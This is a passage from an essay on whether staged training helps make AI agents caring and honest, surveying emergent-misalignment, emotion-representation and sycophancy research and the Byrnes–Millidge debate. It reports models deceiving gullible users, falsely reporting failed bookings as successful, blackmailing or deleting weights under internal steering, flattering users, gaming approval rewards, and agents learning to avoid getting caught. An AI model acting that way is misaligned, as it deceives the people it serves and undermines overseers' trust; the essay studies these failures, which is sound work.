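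Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic about training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This judgment covers a large body of work and was published in December, after incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes the methods that worked best on older models and found that an obvious method failed, but it is a reason not to assume that advice and stories will work equally well everywhere.

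Kutasov's team found one such limit. Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Its good conduct depended partly on the Claude character, and without it the model seems to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave.

### One bad lesson

Late training can also change a model far more broadly than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The harm therefore came more from the apparent intent of the code's author than from the code itself.

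*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, 27.7% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning reduced this to zero. Adding the pattern to a model without the bad fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. On this account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them nasty, and narrow fine-tuning can be enough to select one. That would explain how a small amount of late training can have such a broad effect, and it also means that something from pretraining has lasted.

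Other evidence points to the model's earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers would be afterward. They also tried several learning schedules, but none clearly taught the narrow lesson with less broad misalignment.

Researchers disagree about how large and stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With the lengths matched, the researchers could misalign the models, realign them and misalign them again, each round of training undoing the effect of the last. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark published in November,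 notes that emergent misalignment appears across many kinds and sizes of model, and that the measured amount can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

Tice and colleagues tested whether early training in good values protects a model against this. They fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, and no version of pretraining consistently helped. One model, pretrained on billions of tokens about well-behaved AIs and then fine-tuned on the financial advice, recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. These results count against the hope that values taught from the start of training will be hard to remove, although model raising would rewrite all of the training text, whereas Tice and colleagues added 1%.

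## Must an agent have internal states of its own to recognise another's welfare?

Whether a designer teaches care early or late, the agent must connect it to some representation of the other's welfare. Suppose a robot has watched Ruth for a year. Its network probably contains a pattern of activity that occurs when she is in pain, because the pattern helps it predict what she will do next. But the pattern has no label and, as with Turner's example of the tree, nobody could have known before training where it would be. So a programmer who wants to write "lose reward when Ruth is in pain" has no term for her pain to put in the formula. This is the grounding problem, and developmental roboticists think that the robot's own states can solve it.

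Some definitions of empathy settle the matter in advance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats one by de Vignemont and Singer, on which an empathic agent is in a state that matches the other person's, entered it by observing that person, and knows that the person is its source. An agent with no states of its own can't meet that definition. But a fixed empathy reward only needs *Ŵ* to be accurate, and a doctor can recognize a kidney stone without ever having had one. (The doctor has presumably had other pains.)

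### Three routes to a labeled concept

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes three ways to put a concept such as "she is in pain" into a form that a reward function can use.

One approach is to copy biology by giving the AI human-like emotions, which it learns to model. Its own fear then identifies which of its concepts predicts fear, and a fixed circuit can detect that concept when the AI thinks about someone else. It is hard to decide how many emotions to include. Byrnes would like to leave out spite, but an AI that has never had an emotion may be unable to simulate it in someone else. He suggests that spite might have to be present at a very low setting, or only during training.

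The interpretability route doesn't require the AI to feel anything. The AI watches many people, for example on YouTube, and forms concepts of their emotions because these improve its predictions. Programmers then search the network for the concepts and label them. Byrnes leans toward this route, but it faces what he calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Once the programmers have connected a concept to reward, they must decide whether to keep correcting the connection. If they do, the AI will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant, and it will learn the labels rather than the intended meaning. If they stop, the AI will keep learning about the world, and the old connection will gradually lose its meaning. Byrnes dislikes both options but tentatively prefers to keep correcting.

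The last route is to build the concepts in by hand, which Byrnes suspects is incoherent. Listing the emotions is easy, but it is hard to connect an emotion such as grief to everything that can indicate it, from a slow voice to a pile of unopened mail. The AI has to learn those connections from experience.

All three routes would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has. Byrnes also hasn't decided whether his favorite plan, an AI that takes pride in finding and sharing the truth, would need human-like emotions to work.

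### A caregiver who supplies the label

The developmental approach resembles the biological one. A robot can sense when its own battery is low, but not what that state would look like on someone else's face. It can learn this from a caregiver who copies its expressions and so provides some of the labels for its internal states.

Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007), in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*, turned this into a working model. The word "intuitive" refers to the fact that parents copy their babies without planning to. The robot learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the link between two things whenever both are active at once:

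change in link = *η* × expression seen × own state

Here *η* is a learning rate. Nobody has to name an emotion. Asada adds in *Artificial Pain* that the robot began with only pleasure and displeasure, and developed happiness, surprise, anger and other states by interacting with its caregiver. So the caregiver helped shape the robot's states as well as label them.

The rule tolerates some inconsistency. Suppose each pairing adds one unit to a link. Of the 100 times the robot is in distress, Ruth frowns along with it 70 times and smiles to reassure it 30 times. She also smiles all 100 times it is content. A smile is then linked to contentment by 100 units and to distress by 30, which is enough for the robot to read a smile as contentment. If she had smiled every time it was in distress, a smile would be linked equally to both states.

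In *Robots grow up* (Robohub, 2016), the roboticist Angelica Lim describes robots that learned from a caregiver's voice and face. The robots had two bodily states: "flourishing", when the battery, motors and temperature were all in order, and "distress", when something was wrong, such as a hot motor or a noise loud enough to overwhelm the microphones. If the caregiver said "poor robot" in a slow, sorrowful voice, the robot later expressed distress slowly, in a way that resembled sadness. A robot that was scolded later expressed the same distress with the abrupt, intense movements of anger.

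Lim was studying how robots express their states. If robots used the same pairings to read people, the scolded robot might recognize distress in Ruth when she shouted and miss it when she went quiet. The labels therefore depend on the caregiver's habits. Lim also cites a study of people who grew up in Eastern European orphanages with little attention from caregivers. They had difficulty matching happy, sad and fearful faces to situations, though they could match angry ones. They had surely been happy, sad and afraid themselves, so having the states was apparently not enough to recognize them in others.

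### Pain first, shared pain later

Asada would start by giving a robot a system for feeling pain. The robot would come to register pain in others through mirroring, then pass through the stages of empathy described earlier and arrive at what he calls proto-morality. If Ruth burned her hand, the robot would recall a similar injury of its own and do whatever had helped then.

He and his colleagues have built a sensor for the first step. It is a soft silicone cylinder containing a disk filled with iron particles, which sits above four flat coils. Pressure moves the disk and changes the coils' electrical properties, so the sensor can estimate force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a much sharper signal than a rubbing finger.

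The sensor can tell a harmful touch from a gentle one, but nothing yet makes the robot mind being hit. Asada distinguishes information about a pain's location and strength from the accompanying feeling and motivation, and connecting the two is the first unsolved problem on his list. A programmer could start with one line of code that subtracts 5 from the reward for each hammer blow. The robot would also have to recall its own pain when it saw someone else's and then choose a helpful action. Asada lists both steps as unsolved too, and he calls the moral part of the proposal "fantasy" for now.

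Even if all this worked, the robot's memories might be a poor guide to what a person needs. Its remedy for an overheated motor may be to shut down for ten minutes, which would not treat a burn.

### Reading a partner by reading oneself

Yoshida and Man solved a simple version of the grounding problem without a caregiver. In their 2025 tests, a fixed network with random weights turned each agent's energy level into a display of five numbers, which served as a face. Both agents had the same network. The Possessor knew its own energy and its own display, so it could train a decoder to work backward from one to the other. Training reduced the average of

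(decoded energy − actual energy)²

The Possessor then applied the decoder to its partner's display to estimate the partner's drive. This estimate counted toward its own drive with a weight of 0.5. The Possessor never received the partner's true energy as input. The decoder learned from data that the agent collected while learning to act, so there was no separate early stage for training it.

Training the decoder more than doubled how long pairs lasted when the Possessor had both coupling and observation. With coupling alone, the gain was smaller, from 1,628 steps with an untrained decoder to 2,147 with a trained one, and less certain because the margins of error overlapped.

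The method assumes that both agents show their states in the same way. To see what happens when they don't, suppose the display is a single number, and the robot's own display is twice its energy. The robot learns to halve any display it sees. Its energy is −0.2 and its partner's is −0.8, close to the −1 at which the episode ends. As in the five-position world, drive is the square of the distance from a set point of 0, and a meal adds 0.1. If the robot eats, its drive falls from 0.04 to 0.01, which earns it 0.03. The reward for feeding the partner depends on how the partner shows its state:

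| Partner's display | Decoded energy before and after a meal | Reward for feeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the robot's (2 × energy) | −0.8, then −0.7 | 0.075 |
| Reserved (0.5 × energy) | −0.2, then −0.175 | 0.005 |
| Polite (2 × energy + 1.6) | 0, then 0.1 | −0.005 |

The robot feeds the first partner and lets the other two go hungry. The polite partner looks perfectly fed when it is close to collapse, so a meal appears to make it too full. Making the robot care more by raising the coupling weight would help little. The weight would have to exceed 3.2 before the robot fed the reserved partner, and no weight would make it feed the polite one until that partner's energy fell below −0.85.

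When Ruth is smiling but exhausted, she could correct the robot's error by telling it that she is exhausted. After enough of these reports, the robot could use them to train a decoder that infers her state from her displays, without relying on its own energy level. An agent's own states provide labels without anyone having to report them, but these labels work well mainly for partners who resemble the agent. The swap in Empathic DQN has the same limitation.

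### Does a shared concept bring a shared motive?

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues that an agent that uses the same concepts to learn about itself and others will also start to care about others. A brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns a model that predicts reward from its concepts. An efficient learner uses largely the same concept for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain", since separate versions of everything would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. The reward model may therefore react to someone else's pain as if it were the agent's own. On this view, empathy began as an error of generalization, which evolution later strengthened for kin and weakened for rivals.

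The theory predicts more empathy toward those who are more similar, and studies of people find this. Millidge also cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. In another study, Israeli and Palestinian adolescents first showed a brain response to the suffering of both groups, then suppressed it for the other group. This fits an automatic reaction that people learn to override, but an innate drive would produce the same pattern.

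Byrnes objected that the error should correct itself, and made the point in *Against empathy-by-default* by comparing tofu with feta. Suppose the robot predicts reward by adding up one value for refueling, one for itself and one for Ruth. Docking brings it a reward of 1, so it assigns 0.5 to refueling and 0.5 to itself. The first time it sees Ruth eat lunch, it predicts a reward of 0.5, which is empathy in Millidge's sense. But her lunches bring it no reward. After many lunches and many charges, the values settle at 1/3 for refueling, 2/3 for itself and −1/3 for Ruth, so the robot still predicts 1 for docking but now predicts 0 for Ruth's lunch.

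The robot still uses one concept of refueling for both of them, and Byrnes accepts that this kind of overlap lasts, but the motive disappears. In this simple model, the robot would briefly value a new neighbor's lunch at 1/3, until it learned that the neighbor's meals bring it nothing either.

Millidge replied that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He also agreed that strong training would remove the effect, and said he meant it as something designers could build on. Byrnes thinks the brain has some way to detect when it is simulating another person and can then withhold the correction. By the end of the exchange, both relied on an extra mechanism to explain why adults still care.

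A reader suggested another source of lasting concern, which is that children might learn to value other people's welfare because their own depends on it. Something like this can happen in adults. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four experiments with 1,500 Americans, which tested whether people come to value another person's happiness itself after learning that it predicts their own reward. Byrnes doubts that such lessons survive a change of circumstances. He learned throughout childhood that he must not drive a car, but started driving without hesitation once he was old enough.

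If the hook really is temporary, a designer would have to introduce the empathy reward early to use it. In the example above, this would support staging only as a way to save the robot some learning time. An empathy reward makes Ruth's lunch rewarding to the robot whenever the reward is introduced, so the robot would learn the new value from any starting point.

The two also agree on a point that matters more for grounding. Millidge expects any capable predictor to learn to model other minds, whether or not it cares about them, because this greatly improves its predictions. The interpretability route starts from the same premise.

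### What language models learn from text

Language models are a good test of that premise, since they learn from text without a battery, skin or a caregiver who mirrors them. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found in *Emotions Where Art Thou* that models arrange emotions along a small number of internal directions. They found the same structure across eight datasets in five languages, and could change which emotion a model perceived in a text while preserving the text's meaning.

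Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in more detail. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, whose activity they could measure in any other text.

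In one test close to Ruth's case, a user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol and no longer have any pain. As the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the direction for "terrified" became more active in the network's later layers, although the message was just as cheerful. A *Ŵ* that counted happy words would not have detected the danger.

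The results for hidden feelings were less convincing. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified which of 15 emotions a speaker was concealing 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the classifier responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it may have learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. It remains unclear whether anyone could use such a model to tell that Ruth isn't fine when she says she is.

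The study also bears on Millidge's theory. Claude represents the current speaker's emotions along one set of directions and the other party's along another, and the two sets are nearly unrelated. Claude therefore seems to have the duplicate concepts that Millidge considered wasteful. But the sets separate the speaker from the other party, rather than Claude from everyone else. The user's fear when the user is speaking is represented in much the same way as the assistant's fear when the assistant is speaking, and the same pattern holds for two invented characters. So the model uses the same two sets for itself and others, and whose turn it is to speak determines which set applies to whom.

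These representations affect behavior. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made an earlier version of the model more likely to commit blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states functional emotions and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything.

Research on pain provides the clearest evidence against the idea that an agent must use its own internal states to recognise another's welfare. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction for pain in all 25 open models they tested, including those that had only been pretrained. In conversations, it responded to harm directed at the model but not to the user's suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. These models evidently detect a user's suffering without relying on their representation of harm to themselves.

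The same study gives reason to doubt that pain would make an agent kind. The researchers strengthened the pain direction in Qwen 2.5 models and gave them buttons that would delete the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Across these tests and others on fine-tuned models, the models chose harmful buttons in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without the intervention. They did so even when the button offered them nothing. Tagliabue and colleagues think that pain disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. A robot in Asada's program would have learned to connect its pain with other people's, which these models had not, so the result shows only that the pain system can cause harm without that connection.

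An agent may also be unable to identify its own states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes models that didn't report pain after researchers had added it to their internal activity. Just before the report, a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness at least 98% of the time. An outside observer with access to the network could therefore identify a state that the model didn't name, which favors the interpretability route over one that depends on the agent's understanding of itself.

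### Experience before the empathy term

An agent therefore doesn't seem to need states of its own to recognize another's, though someone it learned from, directly or indirectly, must have had them. Language models learned about pain from people who had been in pain and wrote about it. But they learned a concept of pain as it appears in text. Sofroniew and colleagues tested the concepts they studied on stories and messages, many written by a model, and not against a real person's condition. A household robot would also have to connect the concept to Ruth's face, voice and way of walking.

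All of this takes experience, and some of that experience has to come before the empathy term can help. Programmers following the interpretability route would first let the robot learn to predict people, then locate the concept in what it had learned, and only then reward it for Ruth's welfare. This sequence is very short and doesn't require easy days before hard ones, a falling learning rate or a caregiver who gradually withdraws. Yoshida and Man's agents didn't need the delay, because their decoder learned while the coupling was already on. But their early mistakes wasted only simulated energy, and a designer whose robot lived with Ruth would have good reason to wait until *Ŵ* was reasonably accurate.

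The best evidence that grounding needs more than this comes from an experiment in which a robot learned to match a person's gestures to its own only if its blurred vision sharpened gradually. But the person chose gestures at random. A caregiver who copied the robot would have paired the robot's gestures with matching ones even if its vision had been perfect, much as caregivers do for babies in Heyes's account of how they learn to match expressions.

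A critical period could even make grounding worse, because Ruth's signals will change as she gets older. If a stroke weakened one side of her face, a robot that could no longer revise what it learned in its first year might misread her as badly as the robot in the example misread its polite partner.

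## Does a staged upbringing make a reward harder to game?

A fixed empathy reward depends on *Ŵ*, not on Ruth's actual welfare, however well the robot learns to read her. The two usually rise together, because the easiest way for a clumsy robot to get a smile is to do something kind. A more capable robot could also get one by flattering her, keeping bad news from her, or holding a photograph of her smiling in front of its own camera. Advocates of staging hope that a robot with a good upbringing would not trick its camera this way.

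### When approval is the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

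OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also made other changes that contributed, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

Meta ran a cleaner test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which they do about once in a thousand messages. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted toward the reward, and tried them on real users:

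| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still typing. Han and colleagues dealt with this mainly by choosing a smaller weight, which is like lowering *b*. That reduced the gaming, but the use of "bye" still nearly tripled.

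In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used thumbs-up ratings from simulated users to reward a small chat model that had already been through safety training. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to steal or take drugs, because those users liked the encouragement. It also learned to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

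The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users gullible. The model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find gullible users even when they are rare, but not how many real people would reward bad advice, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so.

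Approval rewards aren't the only source of flattery, though. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the usual explanation. People who compare two answers may prefer the one that agrees with them, a reward model learns from their choices that agreement is good, and further training amplifies the tendency to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by testing three families of open models after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before training on any such comparisons as they were at the end. The comparison stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers.

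That finding applies to training on fixed sets of comparisons, and it doesn't contradict the experiments in which a chatbot learned from its own users' reactions. But it means a designer who removed every approval term from the reward could still end up with an agent that flatters people.

### How much time an upbringing buys

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 when its camera detects Ruth smiling. Helping her earns this reward, but the effort subtracts 0.3. Showing the camera a photograph of her smile earns the same reward, because the camera can't tell the difference, and the effort subtracts only 0.1. The robot spends its first year in a house with no photographs. By the end of the year, it values helping at 0.7 and faking at 0, because it has never tried faking. Ruth then puts a photograph of herself on the shelf, which gives the robot its first chance to fake a smile.

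The robot keeps learning at a rate of 0.1. It also keeps exploring: on one step in twenty it picks at random between helping and faking, so it fakes on 2.5% of steps. After *n* tries, it values faking at

0.9 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>)

The first 0.9 is the net reward from faking, 1 minus 0.1. The second is the share of the old estimate kept at each update. The estimated value of faking is 0.69 after 14 tries and 0.71 after 15, when it overtakes the value of helping. The robot tries faking on 2.5% of steps, so 15 tries take about 600 steps. After that, it fakes nearly all the time.

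So the sheltered year delayed the switch by about 600 steps. The delay has some value, because a robot that had the photograph from the start and happened to try it first would have settled on it at once. A learning rate of 0.01 would increase the delay to about 6,000 steps. But the robot still ends up faking, as the convergence argument for simple learners implies.

The designer can prevent the switch only by stopping the learning or slowing it so sharply that it effectively stops. With the rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on from the earlier example, the value of faking would never pass 0.45, and the robot would keep helping forever.

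A robot that has stopped learning can't adjust when its help starts to do harm. After a fall, Ruth needs to rebuild the strength in her legs by getting up and fetching things herself. She now frowns each time the robot brings her glasses, which counts as −1, so the help is worth −1.3. A robot still learning at a rate of 0.1 would value the help below zero after five tries. The robot that has stopped learning still values it at 0.7, so it keeps fetching her glasses while her legs get weaker.

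### Updating too much or too little

Byrnes describes the same dilemma for far more capable agents in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He distinguishes learning that changes beliefs, such as hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, from learning that changes desires, such as trying an activity and loving it. A useful AI must keep learning about the world, but it is less clear whether it should keep updating its desires.

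If it does, its desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including the parts the designer got wrong. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI whose reward includes human feedback kidnaps people's families to make them give it good ratings. He sees one consolation, which is that a designer can read the reward function and ask what would score well. This is the advantage already noted for a fixed empathy reward.

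If the updating stops, two other problems appear. The first, which Byrnes calls the minor one, is path dependence. The AI will keep wanting whatever it wants at that moment, and that can depend on its surroundings, the order of its experience or even the random numbers it started from.

Byrnes worries more about drifting concepts, a problem he also sees with labels that nobody keeps correcting. Suppose the robot stops updating its desires when it wants Ruth to be "comfortable", which so far has meant blankets, tea and quiet. Later it reads about hospices, where keeping someone comfortable can mean heavy sedation. Its desire hasn't changed, but the concept now covers something the designer never had in mind. A person who wonders whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing can check by imagining it and noticing how they feel. An AI with a fixed desire and no human-like reactions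 has only the word's associations to go on. Byrnes expects the resulting mistakes to be blatant, though he admits he has no crisp argument for that.

Early lessons in a staged upbringing can therefore outlast a reward that contradicts them only if something stops the agent from updating, which leaves it vulnerable when concepts drift.

A reader of Byrnes's post proposed an "alignment curriculum" instead, in which people would talk to AIs and teach them as they raise children, before the AIs become superintelligent. Byrnes agreed that designers need to plan the training environment along with the reward. But he thinks that no environment can make up for a bad reward function, partly because the AI eventually enters the real world, where its training continues outside any programmer's control. A mouse that learned early in life that the smell of cheese means food will generally unlearn this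 once the smell stops predicting food.

Byrnes also gives a better argument for a lasting upbringing, which is that an agent with foresight can protect its own desires. He has never smoked, for example, because he doesn't want to become someone who wants cigarettes. The robot in the example tried faking at random, as simple learners do. A robot that wanted Ruth to be well and understood how its own learning worked could foresee that using the photograph might change what it wanted, and so never pick it up. It would then never reach the 15 tries, and nobody would have to switch off its learning.

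The same foresight would also protect bad desires. A robot that had grown fond of being thanked could avoid any situation in which Ruth might teach it otherwise. This makes it more important to get the first year right, and harder to correct any mistakes afterward.

### Learning about people only when they are present

Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at a set time is too crude. He is more interested in stopping some of them, which he suspects human brains already do. The brain updates a learned model of people while its innate detectors for faces, voices and touch signal that someone is there. When nobody is there, the model stops learning but keeps responding to *thoughts* of people. This would explain why compassion learned face to face doesn't wear off whenever the other person leaves the room.

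Suppose Ruth goes away for a week and the robot skips watering her plants, and no one frowns at it. A robot that updates its desires all the time learns that her wishes don't matter while she's gone. If its social reactions update only when she's present, the thought of her coming home to dead plants stays as unpleasant as before.

Selective updating protects people who are absent, but an agent flatters people who are present, when its learning is switched on. A photograph of a face might also switch it on. Selective updating therefore does little to prevent the two kinds of gaming that threaten Ruth most.

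Byrnes has since decided that he made too much of selective updating. His original illustration was a supernatural being that offers him a series of buttons. The first puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, the button destroys a planet of peaceful aliens and gets his wife a small bubble tea. He wouldn't press it even though no one would find out, and in 2025 he attributed this partly to selective updating. A year later, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* said that paused updates on their own produce things like phobias, not niceness. For example, someone who panics at the thought of a spider may never learn that the ones in the garden are harmless. Byrnes now thinks he wouldn't press the button because his reward depends on whether he *believes* the aliens are suffering.

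### Rewarding what the robot believes

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world around it. He thinks nearly every reward function in the research literature fits this description. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such a reward can punish only the lies that someone catches, so a capable agent will learn to avoid getting caught rather than to stop lying.

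In the photograph example, Ruth might sometimes catch the robot faking and frown, which counts as −1. If she catches it at random with probability *q*, faking is worth 0.9 − 2*q* on average, which is less than helping is worth if she catches more than one attempt in ten. But a robot that can tell when she is in the next room will learn that faking is worth −1.1 in front of her and still worth 0.9 while she is next door.

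Byrnes recommends using traps, such as leaving the photograph out and watching through a hidden camera, to test the robot but not to teach it. Punishing the robot whenever it takes the bait could teach it to avoid being caught without removing its motive to fake. Similarly, a man harshly punished for trying to escape from prison still wants to get out, and he will leave if a riot leaves the gate open and the guards gone. The robot could also learn "don't fake when someone might notice", even though "don't fake" is a simpler rule. Game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

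If the reward depended on the robot's thoughts instead of its camera, holding up Ruth's picture would earn nothing, because the robot knows that this makes her no happier. After subtracting 0.1 for effort, each attempt at faking would be worth −0.1, and no number of attempts would be worth more than helping. Byrnes thinks human social instincts depend on thoughts in this way, including the two he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

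One reader objected that the robot could also game a reward based on its thoughts. Any device that reads those thoughts will make mistakes, so the robot would learn to care about Ruth unless it can fool the device. It might learn to produce the pattern of activity that the device mistakes for sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks curiosity, which also rewards what goes on in an agent's head, makes AI more dangerous.

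How bad this is depends on how the mistakes arise. Suppose the device wrongly reports that Ruth is better off in a fraction *p* of the robot's fakes. Faking is then worth *p* − 0.1, and it beats helping only if *p* is above 0.8. A device that was wrong half the time would still be good enough if its mistakes were random. But a learner soon stops trying tricks at random and repeats whichever one worked, so a single trick that fools the device every time is enough to make faking beat helping. Even with a perfect reading of the robot's beliefs, two problems from Sympathy Reward remain. The robot could avoid finding out how Ruth is, or make her truly happy with drugs.

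Rewarding a robot's thoughts removes the crudest kind of gaming. Apart from the short delay that grounding requires, this is true however the robot was raised.

### Honest motives before sneaky ones

The strongest case for a critical period is that a young AI might learn to earn approval honestly before it is clever enough to earn it dishonestly. A designer who froze its desires between those two stages would lock in the honest motives. Byrnes considers this argument in his *Notes* and doubts that the honest motives would come first.

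In the sheltered year, every smile the robot saw came after real help. Wanting Ruth to be better off and wanting the camera to register a smile led to the same actions and rewards, so nobody watching could have told which of the two the robot had learned. Once the photograph arrives, the two motives lead to different actions. A robot that wants Ruth to be better off ignores it, while one that wants the camera to register a smile will start faking smiles that afternoon, without needing 15 tries, if it understands what a photograph is.

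Byrnes expects an AI to learn the worse motive first because he thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Ruth reacts within seconds to how honest the robot seems, so a system that learns by predicting her will pick that up early, whereas the robot's actual honesty may not affect her for weeks, if ever. If he is right, the robot's desires are wrong from the first update, so there is no honest period to preserve, and freezing them early would only make the mistake permanent.

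He is also reluctant to lock in even values that seem beyond dispute. Fixing an AI's belief that torture is bad rules out moral growth and produces something brittle, but if designers leave that belief open, they can't predict what the AI will want after enough new technology and ideas. He finds both choices unacceptable but leans toward leaving values open, because human societies already live that way.

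An advocate of staging could answer that the sheltered year was badly designed. It left out the cases that would have taught the robot the difference between a smile and Ruth's welfare, much as a language model trained on only the safest web pages became less safe. A better curriculum would introduce the photograph early, under supervision, and never reward the robot for using it. But in Ruth's house the same problem returns, because the robot may learn which fakes she notices. A simulator could score every fake correctly because it has access to the true state. The robot might then learn to value real welfare, or learn only that fakes fail in simulators.

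No experiment has tested whether an agent learns to be honest before it learns to seem honest. The nearest evidence comes from language models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, which had only learned to predict text, to finished products. They found two kinds of deference with different origins. All the base models already shifted their answers toward a claim in the question, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable. But when a user objected to a correct answer, the base models mostly kept it. Every version with later training gave in more often than the base model it came from.

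When the objection named another answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

Models therefore go through a stage before they learn to give in to objections, which slightly supports the lock-in argument. But a text-only model that sticks to its answer may have no commitment to the truth and may simply not have learned to please users yet. The result also depends on the kind of pressure. When Yang and colleagues pushed back with arguments and citations as well as plain disagreement, their text-only models abandoned correct answers between 59% and 78% of the time.

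Beren Millidge gives culture more weight in human values than Byrnes does, and his reply was more hopeful. He points out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and watched them suffer without objecting. Concern for distant strangers developed largely because people reasoned about their sympathies and extended them. Some of those who grew up with this wider concern came to feel it as strongly as any instinct. A language model is trained on writing about all of this before anyone rewards it for winning approval. Millidge therefore thinks an AI could have a good idea of what honesty is, and perhaps some attachment to it, before it has any reason to fake it. He would rather have a being with the morals of Claude Opus rule the world than a randomly chosen human.

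Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine, which he credits to their imitation of people. But he expects future systems to be shaped more by trial-and-error learning and less by imitation, and he thinks competition will favor AIs that are more aggressive and more willing to bend rules. He also disagrees about how culture works in people. He thinks they adopt the values of those they admire because innate drives make them want to. New moral movements still draw on old feelings such as compassion or indignation, rather than taking up arbitrary causes.

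Millidge's argument is the best available reason to think that the good motive could come first, but the same training text is also full of flatterers, and models trained on it already defer to professors. Training on this text gives a model the concepts of honesty and of seeming honest at about the same time. Which one it acts on may depend on what the later rewards favor.

### Can the robot game its caregiver?

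Staging adds a caregiver, and a caregiver who sees through tricks would help more than any schedule. Ruth is badly placed to do that. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge its answers, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that most raters share. Users reveal more about themselves. After a year in Ruth's house, the robot has learned what cheers her up, what she'd rather not hear and when she is too tired to check.

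She may not mind, either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased, while their own opinions became more extreme and more certain. In more serious cases, flattery can damage a person's ability to recognize it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, describes conversations in which people told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation, and they took its ordinary supportive phrases as further evidence that they were right.

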